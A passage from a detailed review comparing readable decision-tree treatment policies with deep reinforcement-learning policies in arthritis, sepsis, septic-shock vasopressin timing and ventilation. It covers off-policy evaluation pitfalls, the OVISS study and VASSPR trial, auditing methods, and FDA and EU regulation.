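| Clinicians | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64.1 |
| Two commonest | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 566 | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 278 |
| Three commonest | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
| Best outcome of two commonest | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.7) | 19.2 | 80.7 (75.7 to 93.9) | 15.5 |
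| Best outcome of three commonest | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17.1 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on grouped states | 0.0 (−4.2 to 3.7) | 3.0 | 86.0 (80.3 to 92.3) | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19.3 |
| CQL | −0.9 (−5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
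| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

In arthritis, giving the most common treatment raised the estimated value by 1.8, meaning the average activity score would fall from 11.1 to 9.3. This gain is several times the spread between splits, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confounding is a more serious worry. Suppose two patients both score 12, but one of them tells the doctor that the drug is wearing off. The doctor switches that patient and leaves the other alone. At the next visit, the patient who stayed on the drug will probably be doing better, even if the new drug works well. Because the policy mostly recommends staying, its estimated benefit will be too high. The model used 33 variables, which may capture some of these differences, but a registry can't record everything a patient says. Other groups will also find the arthritis result hard to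 check. Matsson and colleagues published their code, but the registry's owner sells access to the data.

In sepsis, the most-common-treatment policy scored 74.1 against the clinicians' 71.6, or about 12 more survivors per 1,000 patients. With an effective sample size of 64 patients, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, more than three times the difference. The clinicians' score also falls within the policy's interquartile range, so the policy scored below the clinicians' usual result in at least a quarter of the splits. The policy with three treatments per leaf is better supported, with a gain of 3.5 points and a standard error of roughly 2.4. This result is encouraging but still compatible with no gain.

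### Why the highest scores are the least believable

If the sepsis scores were right, 14% of patients would die under the clinicians, 5% under the deep Q-network and 1% under random dosing. The last figure is implausible. Sun and Tang found that small effective samples can push estimates upwards when most patients survive, and the random-dosing score is an extreme case. With an effective sample size of 1.6, most splits produce a score near 100 whatever the policy recommends, and the rest can fall as low as −100.

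Matsson and colleagues call the figures in the table averages, but some of them can only be medians, which hide the bad splits. When a few splits give −100 and most give nearly 100, the median is nearly 100. The upper quartile of the deep Q-network's effective sample size was 8.0, and an effective sample size is never below 1, so the average must be at least 2.75, not the 1.7 in the table. Likewise, a quarter of the random policy's scores were 59.7 or lower and none could exceed 100, so their average can't have been above about 90.

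The result for Q-learning on grouped states is harder to attribute to luck, because it scored at least 80.3 in three-quarters of the splits. But confounding can also produce consistent gains. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because the patients who received the most treatment were also the most likely to die. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that even a policy of giving no drugs has sometimes had a high estimated value compared with current practice.

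The sickest patients are most at risk from this error. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to sepsis, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ-failure scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively, and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had almost never been tried, above the treatment with known bad results. A policy restricted to the most common treatments can't make this mistake, because withholding treatment from these patients was never common.

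We therefore have better evidence about the tree policies than about the reinforcement learning policies, but no good evidence that patients would do better under the trees. With an effective sample size of 1.7, we can't tell whether a deep policy is excellent or terrible.

The comparison also provides little evidence about trees themselves. The effective samples are large because the policies stay close to what clinicians do, so a recurrent network that recommended the most common treatment would probably have had large ones too. Matsson and colleagues tested neither such a network nor a tree trained to maximise reward, such as one grown by CQI. The small gap in predicting sepsis doses, 86.8 against 88.1, suggests that using a tree to copy clinicians loses little predictive performance, but it doesn't show how much the difference would matter to patients.

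### When the majority is wrong

A tree that copies what most clinicians do can improve on individual doctors, although it can't discover a new treatment and repeats any mistake that most doctors make. *Transcendence* (2024), a paper on models that outperform the experts they learn from, explains that always choosing a model's most likely action works like a majority vote among the experts. The vote may find the best action if the experts choose it often enough.

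In an invented example, 90% of the patients in a leaf would survive on the better of two treatments and 80% on the other:

| Doctors who choose the better treatment | Survival under the doctors | Survival under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 40% | 84% | 80% |

The rule corrects the minority's choices when most doctors are right, but it makes care worse when most are wrong, because patients whose doctors had chosen well now get the inferior treatment too.

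The example assumes that doctors disagree about the same kind of patient. They may instead be responding to differences between patients that the tree leaves out. If 30% of the patients in a leaf need a different drug for reasons the records don't show, and their doctors know it, current practice treats everyone correctly, while the majority rule gives that 30% the wrong drug. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that differences in treatment within a leaf reflect doctors' habits only if the recorded state includes every confounder and the tree is deep enough. A shallower tree is easier to read, but it groups patients who are less alike into the same leaf.

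What most doctors do is also a weaker guide where doctors are most divided. Matsson's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), describes how 6,015 patients in the same arthritis registry moved between treatments. Most started with a TNF inhibitor, as guidelines advise. Guidelines are less clear about what to do when that fails, and treatment then varied so much that most patients with many changes of therapy had a sequence no other patient shared. Matsson sees an opportunity in this variation, since standardising the frequent choices could improve care and lower its cost. But where no treatment has a clear majority, the most common one may lead by only a few patients.

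Matsson and colleagues concede that their policies may not be the best ones the data could yield, but argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". This is a good reason to prefer the tree when choosing a policy to test first, especially in arthritis, where the effective sample is about half of the test sample. The argument is weaker for the most-common-treatment policy in sepsis, whose effective sample is only 64 out of 2,297. A policy that stays close to ordinary practice also tends to have small effects, which are hard to confirm by any method. If the sepsis gain of 12 lives per 1,000 were real, a randomised trial would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

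## What happened when a learned rule for septic shock was set against one-line rules?

A policy that makes one yes-or-no decision is easier to compare with a readable rule than one that chooses among 25 doses, and easier to try in a hospital. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned such a policy in the OVISS project, described in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. In past records, patients whose care matched the policy had lower odds of dying, while three one-line rules did worse than clinicians' usual practice. But the researchers chose the rules' cut-offs by hand and fitted no tree to the same data, so OVISS doesn't show whether a readable policy would have done as well.

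### One decision an hour

Norepinephrine is the first vasopressor that doctors give in septic shock. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise blood pressure enough, but they set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to add it. The OVISS policy determines each hour whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give or when to stop.

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from the MIMIC-IV and eICU databases and a group of 18 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each record covered up to 120 hours of shock. The inputs were fixed characteristics, such as age, and 14 hourly variables, including the norepinephrine dose, blood pressure, the SOFA score for organ failure, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

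According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review for intensive-care doctors, the algorithm was fitted Q-iteration. This is a form of Q-learning that uses either a neural network or an ensemble of trees to fit a new set of Q-values in each round. The main article doesn't specify which was used, but it cites Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel's 2005 paper on the tree-based version, so there is no good reason to call OVISS deep reinforcement learning. With either method, nobody could read the policy directly, so Kalimouttou and colleagues explained it with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs.

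Unlike CQL, plain fitted Q-iteration does not penalize actions that doctors rarely took, which The Bottom Line's reviewer considers a patient safety concern.

The reward took 20 points off for a death and added points each hour:

- 1 for surviving the hour
- 1 if lactate fell over the next six hours
- 1 if a low mean arterial pressure rose to at least 65 mmHg within four hours
- 3 if the SOFA score fell over the next six hours
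- 1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

A patient can therefore earn up to 7 points in an hour, and three such hours outweigh the 20-point penalty for a death. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, raise this problem in a guide to appraising such studies. The Bottom Line's reviewer gives another example. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20).

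The reward may also favour vasopressin whether or not it saves lives. Adding a second vasopressor raises the blood pressure and lets doctors reduce the norepinephrine, and the reward gives a point for each. The SOFA score depends partly on the norepinephrine dose, so lowering the dose can add another 3 points even if no organ has recovered.

### Vasopressin for most patients

In the three outside datasets, the policy would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did:

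| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared hours when care agreed with the policy with hours when it didn't, using weights to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 41% of patients died when care differed from the policy, that ratio would mean about 36% died when it agreed. The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were also lower (odds ratio 0.47), but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

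That is a large effect for vasopressin. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which drugs of this type lowered the risk of death by 5%, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. They therefore advise caution, but add that better timing could bring a benefit those trials did not show.

Weighted importance sampling also favoured the policy, by 31 reward points (15 to 52). This estimate probably depends on a small share of the patients. Clinicians and the policy both started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour in only 338 of them. If all 2,362 were in the outside datasets, neither clinicians nor the policy started it in another 509, so the clinicians' decisions matched the policy throughout in about 850 of 10,217 patients, or 8%. In the 628 test patients from the California hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48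 to 129.

### Three thresholds chosen by hand

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran the same mortality analysis on three simple rules for starting vasopressin. All three had significantly worse odds of death than the clinicians' actual decisions. The rules appear below beside the values at which clinicians started the drug, and beside the alternatives that Murray and colleagues consider more relevant:

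| Variable | Rule tested | Middle half of clinicians' starts | Suggested alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | Above 0.7 | 0.17 to 0.69 | Above 0.25 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | Above 4 | 1.8 to 6.8 | Above 2 |
| Hours since shock began | At least 12, with mean arterial pressure below 65 | 1 to 14 | 6 |

The first rule waits for a higher dose than clinicians did in about three-quarters of the cases where they started vasopressin. The other two rules also start it later than the typical clinician did, while the learned policy starts it earlier. The comparison therefore confounds timing with complexity. If early vasopressin helps, a late rule will do badly however it was learned, and an early one-line rule might do well.

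OVISS did include one early rule, but as a check for bias. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested giving everyone vasopressin two hours after shock began, expecting no link with mortality, and found no significant one (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is some evidence that the policy's result doesn't come simply from starting early. It also fits poorly with the view of Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS shows earlier vasopressin improves outcomes but not that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. But a rule that treats everyone at two hours includes patients with mild shock who would soon have recovered. A threshold on the norepinephrine dose would exclude many of them.

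*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) audited one such threshold, a hospital's rule to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among 155 patients, 31% died when care followed the rule and 53% when it didn't. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.44 for following the rule (reported as 2.27 for departing from it), a much stronger association than the learned policy's 0.81.

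This doesn't show that the one-line rule is better. The published percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the rule never received vasopressin, because their norepinephrine stayed below the threshold. They had milder shock, so more of them would have survived anyway. Of the 57 whose care departed from the rule, 38 reached the threshold but didn't get vasopressin. de Nadal adjusted for recorded severity but warns that confounding may remain, as it may in the OVISS analysis.

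A proper test would learn the simple rules from the 3,608 training patients too. With 14 hourly variables and ten cut-offs for each, there are only 140 rules of the form "start when this reading is above that value", so a computer could try them all. The next step would be a depth-3 tree, whose seven tests leave room for the four variables that ranked highest by SHAP value: time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. Its eight leaves would also be less of a limit with two actions than they are with 25 doses. The tree might still lose value if the best time to start depends on finer combinations of readings.

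Such a test would also bear on the main claim for the policy. Romain Pirracchio, the senior author, says in HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* that "there's no one-size-fits-all rule" for septic shock. OVISS didn't measure the benefit of fitting the decision to each patient, which is the difference between the learned policy and the best single threshold.

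### How easily the result disappears

A fairly weak hidden cause could account for the lower mortality. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The E-value is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to explain a result away completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

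When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted to put it above 1. The formula then gives 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. The same steps applied to 0.91, the end of the interval nearest to no effect, give about 1.27. An unrecorded factor that made agreement with the policy 27% more likely and death correspondingly less likely could be enough to make the result nonsignificant.

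Two candidates missing from the records are the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues add the choice of antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more vigilant team, and such a team would probably also do other things sooner.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis:

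| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care agreed with the policy |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pennsylvania patients only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not significant |

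A nonsignificant result doesn't prove there is no benefit. But nothing about septic shock favors one-hour steps over two-hour steps, and The Bottom Line's reviewer describes the reward's values as apparently arbitrary. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, so they would prefer a check in which the smaller rewards can never outweigh death.

In one check for bias, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether agreement with the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, and found no significant link. But the test would probably have found none even if the main result were badly confounded, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both kinds of block.

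Murray and colleagues say that MIMIC-IV and eICU can't reliably identify septic shock by the definition OVISS used. In the published patient characteristics, 1% of the MIMIC-IV patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57% in the Pennsylvania hospitals. The hospitals probably recorded ventilation differently. If so, a policy that uses ventilation as an input would be given different states for similar patients.

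Other observational research gives partial support. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, which used the records of 3,105 patients to imitate a trial, estimated a 30-day mortality in intensive care of 18.5% with early vasopressin and 19.3% without it. This effect is in the same direction as in OVISS but much smaller. The benefit was larger at norepinephrine doses below 0.25 µg/kg/min. In the research that the Society of Critical Care Medicine summarises in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, the norepinephrine dose and lactate at the start of vasopressin predicted death, but time since shock began, the first of the four variables in the SHAP analysis, did not.

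Clinicians have mostly treated OVISS as a reason for further research. Lesnick, writing for JournalFeed, a digest of emergency medicine papers, called it interesting but "not practice-changing". The Bottom Line's reviewer would welcome a bedside trial in which a person checks each decision, but would first update the model with newer offline methods.

### A one-test rule in a trial

A randomised trial of two one-test rules was already under way when OVISS appeared. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, VASSPR, in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. It took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, and compared starting vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until it reached 0.4. Both strategies are decision trees of depth 1 that differ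 only in their cut-off.

The trial randomly assigned each hospital a threshold for its first month, and the hospital then switched thresholds every month. Each patient kept the threshold their hospital was using when their treatment for shock began.

The rule was simple enough to write into an ordinary drug order:

1. A doctor orders norepinephrine for septic shock, and the standard order set offers vasopressin with that month's threshold as the default.
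2. If the doctor leaves vasopressin out, a pop-up alert may offer to add it.
3. The bedside nurse watches the total dose and starts vasopressin at a fixed rate when it reaches the threshold.

The threshold can be applied without software to process 14 variables, and the nurse can see why the infusion is due. Doctors could still depart from the threshold for any patient. If they often did, the two groups would receive similar treatment and a real difference would be harder to detect. In the hospital that de Nadal audited, care followed the local threshold in only 63% of patients.

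The trial may be too small to settle the question. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. About 30% of patients were not expected to reach even the lower threshold, so mortality among the rest would have to drop from 40% to about 32% to produce the whole fall. An odds ratio of 0.81, as in OVISS, would lower mortality in that group only to 35%, and a trial of 2,050 patients has about a 44% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

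Enrolment was due to close at the end of July 2025. The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, listed June 30, 2026 as the completion date for the main data collection. Peltan and colleagues do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

VASSPR can show which of two cut-offs is better, but neither cut-off came from a learning algorithm, and the trial doesn't include a policy that uses more of the patient's readings. Hospitals could also test a complex policy if their record system ran it. The Cleveland Clinic's pilot, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, already uses health-record software to randomise about 300 patients. HospiMedica reports that the OVISS researchers plan to put their model into clinical use.

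The complex policy might be harder to get approved. An ethics board let VASSPR enrol patients without individual consent, partly because both thresholds fell within the range of usual care and doctors could overrule them. It would be harder to argue that a policy falls within usual care when it gives vasopressin to 87% of patients and clinicians gave it to 31%.

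## What can be checked in a tree that cannot be checked in a network?

An ethics board could judge VASSPR's two thresholds by reading them. Clinicians can read a learned tree the same way, and when Lee and colleagues read one of their ventilator trees, they found cut-offs far from those that doctors use. This was not apparent from their trees' good scores. But reading the tree didn't show what the cut-offs should have been, and software can now run some comparable checks on a network.

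### Reading the ventilator tree

The tree has a depth of 4, and Lee and colleagues trained it with penalties for high settings. They printed the half that applies when oxygen saturation is below 97.6%. The main tests in that half concern carbon dioxide in the blood, normally about 35 to 45 mmHg. A ventilator removes more carbon dioxide when it gives larger or more frequent breaths.

| Patients | What the tree does | How Lee and colleagues judged it |
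|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide below 19.5, from 19.5 to 92.1, or above 92.1 | Treats them as three separate groups | Far from the ranges that clinicians aim for |
| Middle group, very high mean airway pressure | Larger breaths and higher PEEP | Plausible, since PEEP may reopen collapsed air sacs and larger breaths may clear carbon dioxide |
| Middle group, low mean airway pressure | Much smaller breaths | Suggests protecting the lungs from overstretching |
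| Above 92.1, systolic blood pressure at least 96 | PEEP of 10 | Sensible, since high PEEP can lower blood pressure |
| Above 92.1, systolic blood pressure below 96 | PEEP of 5, breaths of 7.1 mL/kg | Presumably avoids lowering the blood pressure further |

They also found the cut-offs for mean airway pressure and the P/F ratio closer to bedside practice.

The tree's carbon dioxide cut-offs are a serious fault. A reading of 40 is normal and 85 is dangerous, but the tree puts both in the same middle group. Its smallest breaths, about 3.4 mL/kg, seem to belong to the branch for low airway pressure, so a patient at 85 could get breaths below the usual range of 4 to 8 mL/kg, which would remove even less carbon dioxide. A faster breathing rate could compensate, but the policy doesn't set the rate.

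Lee and colleagues describe the blood pressure test as applying only when carbon dioxide is extremely high, but PEEP can lower blood pressure at any carbon dioxide level. The tree would give higher PEEP to a patient with a carbon dioxide reading of 60, a very high mean airway pressure and a systolic pressure of 80, without checking blood pressure. Every leaf in this half of the tree also gives 40% to 50% oxygen, even to a patient whose saturation has fallen to 80%. This limited use of oxygen appeared to be a success in the ventilator study's scores.

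Reading the tree exposed these faults but didn't repair them. Lee and colleagues published the tree with its cut-offs unchanged. Changing a cut-off from 92.1 to 50, for example, wouldn't be enough, because the treatments in that branch were learned from patients above 92.1. Someone would have to learn new treatments for the larger group and evaluate the whole policy again. Still, a network trained on the same records might have similar faults, and nobody could find them by looking at its weights.

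### Checks on the whole policy

A small tree lets an auditor do four things directly:

- Read every path. A depth-4 tree has at most 16 leaves, so a clinician can judge all its recommendations in one sitting. With a network, a clinician can judge only the recommendations for whichever patients someone has chosen to try.
- Count the patients in each leaf, and how many of them actually received the recommended treatment. Lee and colleagues report neither number, though both would help explain the odd cut-off at 19.5. If 30 patients had received a leaf's treatment and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be almost 10%.
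- Test for contraindications. Suppose a hospital forbids a PEEP of 10 or more when systolic pressure is below 90. The leaf with a PEEP of 10 requires a pressure of at least 96, so it passes. The leaf for very high mean airway pressure puts no limit on blood pressure, so it fails if its PEEP is 10 or more. This test covers every possible patient, whereas running a network on a million invented patients would leave gaps between them.
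- Edit a threshold. If doctors prefer 100 to 96 as the blood pressure cut-off, they can change that number, and the recommendation changes only for patients in that branch with pressures between the two. Retraining a network to make the same correction may alter its choices for other patients. In both cases, the earlier estimate of the policy's value no longer applies.

### What a reader can get wrong

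Readers can easily see reasons in a tree that did not come from its training. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe the blood pressure test as a learned behaviour that offsets the risk of low blood pressure. But the reward gave no credit for maintaining blood pressure or clearing carbon dioxide, and it had no penalty for PEEP. Low blood pressure could affect the tree only through its links with later saturation, and the test could also have arisen by chance in a small group of patients. A split shows that the estimated best treatment differs between two groups, but it doesn't show that the tested variable causes the difference.

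Correlated measurements make a tree's branches harder to interpret. Mean airway pressure depends partly on PEEP and breath size, which the policy sets. A test for very high mean airway pressure may pick out patients with stiff lungs, or patients whom doctors have already put on high PEEP. If it mostly picks out the second group, the branch just continues the present treatment, and the explanation about reopening air sacs does not apply. A variable's absence from the tree also does not prove that it has no influence. Systolic and diastolic pressure usually rise and fall together, so a test on one can stand in for the other.

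The tests may also change when someone refits the tree to slightly different patients. Suppose a split on carbon dioxide beats a split on the P/F ratio by a gain of 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02 on the difference. The P/F ratio would then give the better split in about three out of ten new samples of patients. Near the top of a tree, such a switch can change every test below it, even if the two trees perform equally well. Lee and colleagues report no check of this kind. Refitting their tree to 100 resampled datasets would show how often the carbon dioxide splits reappear and how far the cut-offs move.

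The deeper a tree is, the harder it is for a person to check. Under Matsson and colleagues' settings, a single tree could have up to 100 leaves. A computer can test every leaf for contraindications, but few clinicians would weigh 100 recommendations carefully.

### Checking a network state by state

An auditor can list all of a network's choices if patients fall into a limited number of states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) did this for ICU-Sepsis, the test environment built from the AI Clinician's model. ICU-Sepsis has 717 patient states, and the network receives each one as a list of 47 average readings.

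COOL-MC, the software, runs the network on each state it can reach and records the chosen dose. Once the doses are fixed, the probability p(s) of surviving from state s follows from the probabilities for the states that come next:

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big)\,p(s')$$

with p = 1 for survival and p = 0 for death. In a small example from the paper, one treatment gives a patient a 30% chance of immediate survival and a 70% chance of moving to a state from which 80% survive. The patient's chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. Solving these equations for all the states needs no importance weights or simulated patients. The same approach can answer questions about the course of an illness, such as how many patients survive without ever entering a state of severe organ failure.

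Gross first calculated the best and worst results that any policy could achieve in ICU-Sepsis. The policy that gives the best result may differ from row to row:

| Outcome | Best possible | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| Survival without entering a state in the top quarter for organ failure | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| Entering a state with both severe organ failure and high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

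The 63.3% survival rate is hard to believe for real sepsis patients, because it means that nearly two-thirds would survive even the most harmful dosing. It probably reflects the environment's default assumption about rare doses. The calculations are exact for the model, but they depend on that assumption.

Gross then trained a network to copy the best policy and refined it by reinforcement learning. During this refinement, a "shield" replaced any dose that wasn't optimal in the model. The finished network kept 87.5% of patients alive, the highest percentage possible. It gave no treatment in 32.4% of states, and 10.3% of patients received the maximum dose of both drugs at some point.

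To find out what the network relied on, Gross removed its inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival the most. In a separate test that shuffled each input's values between states, the same variable ranked as the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the condition of the patient's organs. Such a policy could fail badly on patients whose earlier doses didn't match their condition, and this weakness was not visible in the network's perfect survival score.

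Another possible explanation is that past fluid served mainly as a label for the state. The network received only about 700 fixed sets of readings, so any variable that differed clearly between them could help identify the state. The tests can't settle this, because they measure how much an input matters without showing the rule that uses it. A tree that relied on past fluid would show the cut-off and the treatments on either side.

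COOL-MC is still good evidence that networks can be checked. It can also analyse a tree, and reading the tree can't replace that calculation for questions about what happens to patients over several days. The main obstacle, as with SPOT, is that the calculation needs a trustworthy model of the patients.

### Nineteen decisions to review

Another way to make a policy easy to check is to let it decide only where doctors disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, did this for low blood pressure, using 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The possible treatments were fluid, vasopressors, both or neither. Their method has four steps:

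1. Learn how to measure the similarity of two patients, giving most weight to the variables that predict doctors' choices.
2. Find the moments when similar patients received different treatments.
3. Group these moments into "decision regions".
4. Calculate the treatment with the highest expected reward in each region, and follow usual practice everywhere else.

The tree grouped 102,844 hourly records into 19 regions, so one chart could show every recommendation beside what clinicians had done, for three different rewards. Other charts showed the average readings in each region and what tended to follow each treatment.

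All three learned policies scored higher than current practice under weighted importance sampling, between −0.48 and −0.30 compared with −0.67. Their effective sample sizes were also large, between 705 and 785 compared with 1,000 for current practice, because the policies chose only among treatments that doctors often gave. But the reward for survival ran from 0 to 1, so these negative scores must be on some other scale, and we can't convert them into lives saved.

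Reviewing individual regions was more informative. In region 2, where blood pressure was only slightly low and most other readings were unremarkable, clinicians tended to give vasopressors, while two of the policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues thought that withholding treatment might be reasonable. In regions 6 and 7, the policies recommended both drugs for patients who had already received high doses. Clinicians may have held back fluid in region 6 because they feared it would enter the lungs, so Zhang and colleagues marked these cases for further investigation.

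Regions 17 and 18 contained the patients with the lowest blood pressure, and two of the policies recommended doing nothing for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so that the records showed little benefit from any treatment. This resembles the error Gottesman and colleagues found in sepsis, where an algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. A hospital could spot the problem by reading a single chart, even though the scores were favourable.

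Clinicians also changed the policy by asking for extra variables and a focus on patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The estimated gain of the survival-based policy then rose from 0.15 to 0.37, but this may not be a true improvement, because the changes altered the problem the policy was solving.

Inspection couldn't always explain why doctors and the policy disagreed. Zhang and colleagues read the doctors' notes for 50 patients whose treatment differed from the policy's advice. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off vasopressors, but no reasons for particular decisions. The lack of recorded reasons would also hinder anyone auditing a tree.

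Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians could eventually turn the recommendations into guidelines that need no computer. A tree is closer to that goal than a decision region, because a doctor can follow the tree's tests by hand. A decision region is a cluster in many variables, and a table of its average readings isn't enough to determine exactly which patients belong to it.

### What regulators ask

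In the United States, software that supports treatment decisions is generally a medical device unless it meets four legal criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding. To stay outside device regulation, the software must:

- avoid analysing medical images, signals or patterns, such as a series of repeated readings from a monitor
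- work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results
- support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations

A tree helps with the last of these, because a doctor can follow the patient's path through it. But the FDA also recommends a plain-language account of the data and of how the algorithm was developed and validated, as well as warnings when a patient's inputs are missing or unexpected. A printed tree includes none of this. The FDA also doesn't require the model to be simple.

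Time is the larger obstacle in intensive care. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. Decisions to adjust a ventilator or vasopressors every few hours, made with a tree, would probably count. The FDA's examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is getting worse.

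The arthritis tree has a better chance of escaping device regulation. Visits are months apart, and the FDA's examples of software that can escape it include a prioritised list of treatments for a patient's type of arthritis. The version of Matsson and colleagues' policy that keeps the two or three most common treatments could produce such a list. The version that names a single drug would be harder to defend, because the FDA intends to overlook the lack of alternatives only when a single option is clinically appropriate. A policy that fails the criteria can still be used to treat patients if its developer meets the FDA's requirements for devices.

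The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk, whether or not it is readable. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the classification applies when the medical-device rules require an outside body to assess the product, as they do for most decision-support software. The Act's transparency duty requires that users can interpret the system's output and use it properly, and its oversight duty requires that people can monitor and override the system.

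A tree would make both duties easier to meet, since a doctor can see which test led to a recommendation and decide whether it suits the patient. The manufacturer would still need to explain the tree's limits and give staff a practical way to override it. Taylor Wessing also lists duties on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and monitoring after sale, which apply to both trees and networks.

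None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the AI Act, and the duties will now apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The amendment also extends real-world testing to AI in medical devices, subject to safeguards. The duties could change again before then, because the European Commission has proposed making the medical-device rules the main framework and limiting how far the AI Act applies.

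## Do clinicians trust and use a readable rule more?

Clinicians rate trees and short rules as easy to understand, and people can predict what a small model will do more accurately than what a large one will do. Neither finding means that patients get better treatment. In experiments with doctors, adding an explanation to AI advice didn't make the doctors follow the advice more often or reject wrong advice more reliably. But those experiments tested explanations of other kinds of policy, and none randomised clinicians between a tree policy and a deep policy of equal value.

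People often use "trust" or "interpretability" for four different things:

- rating a rule as understandable
- predicting what the rule will recommend for a given patient
- relying on the recommendation when it is right
- rejecting the recommendation when it is wrong

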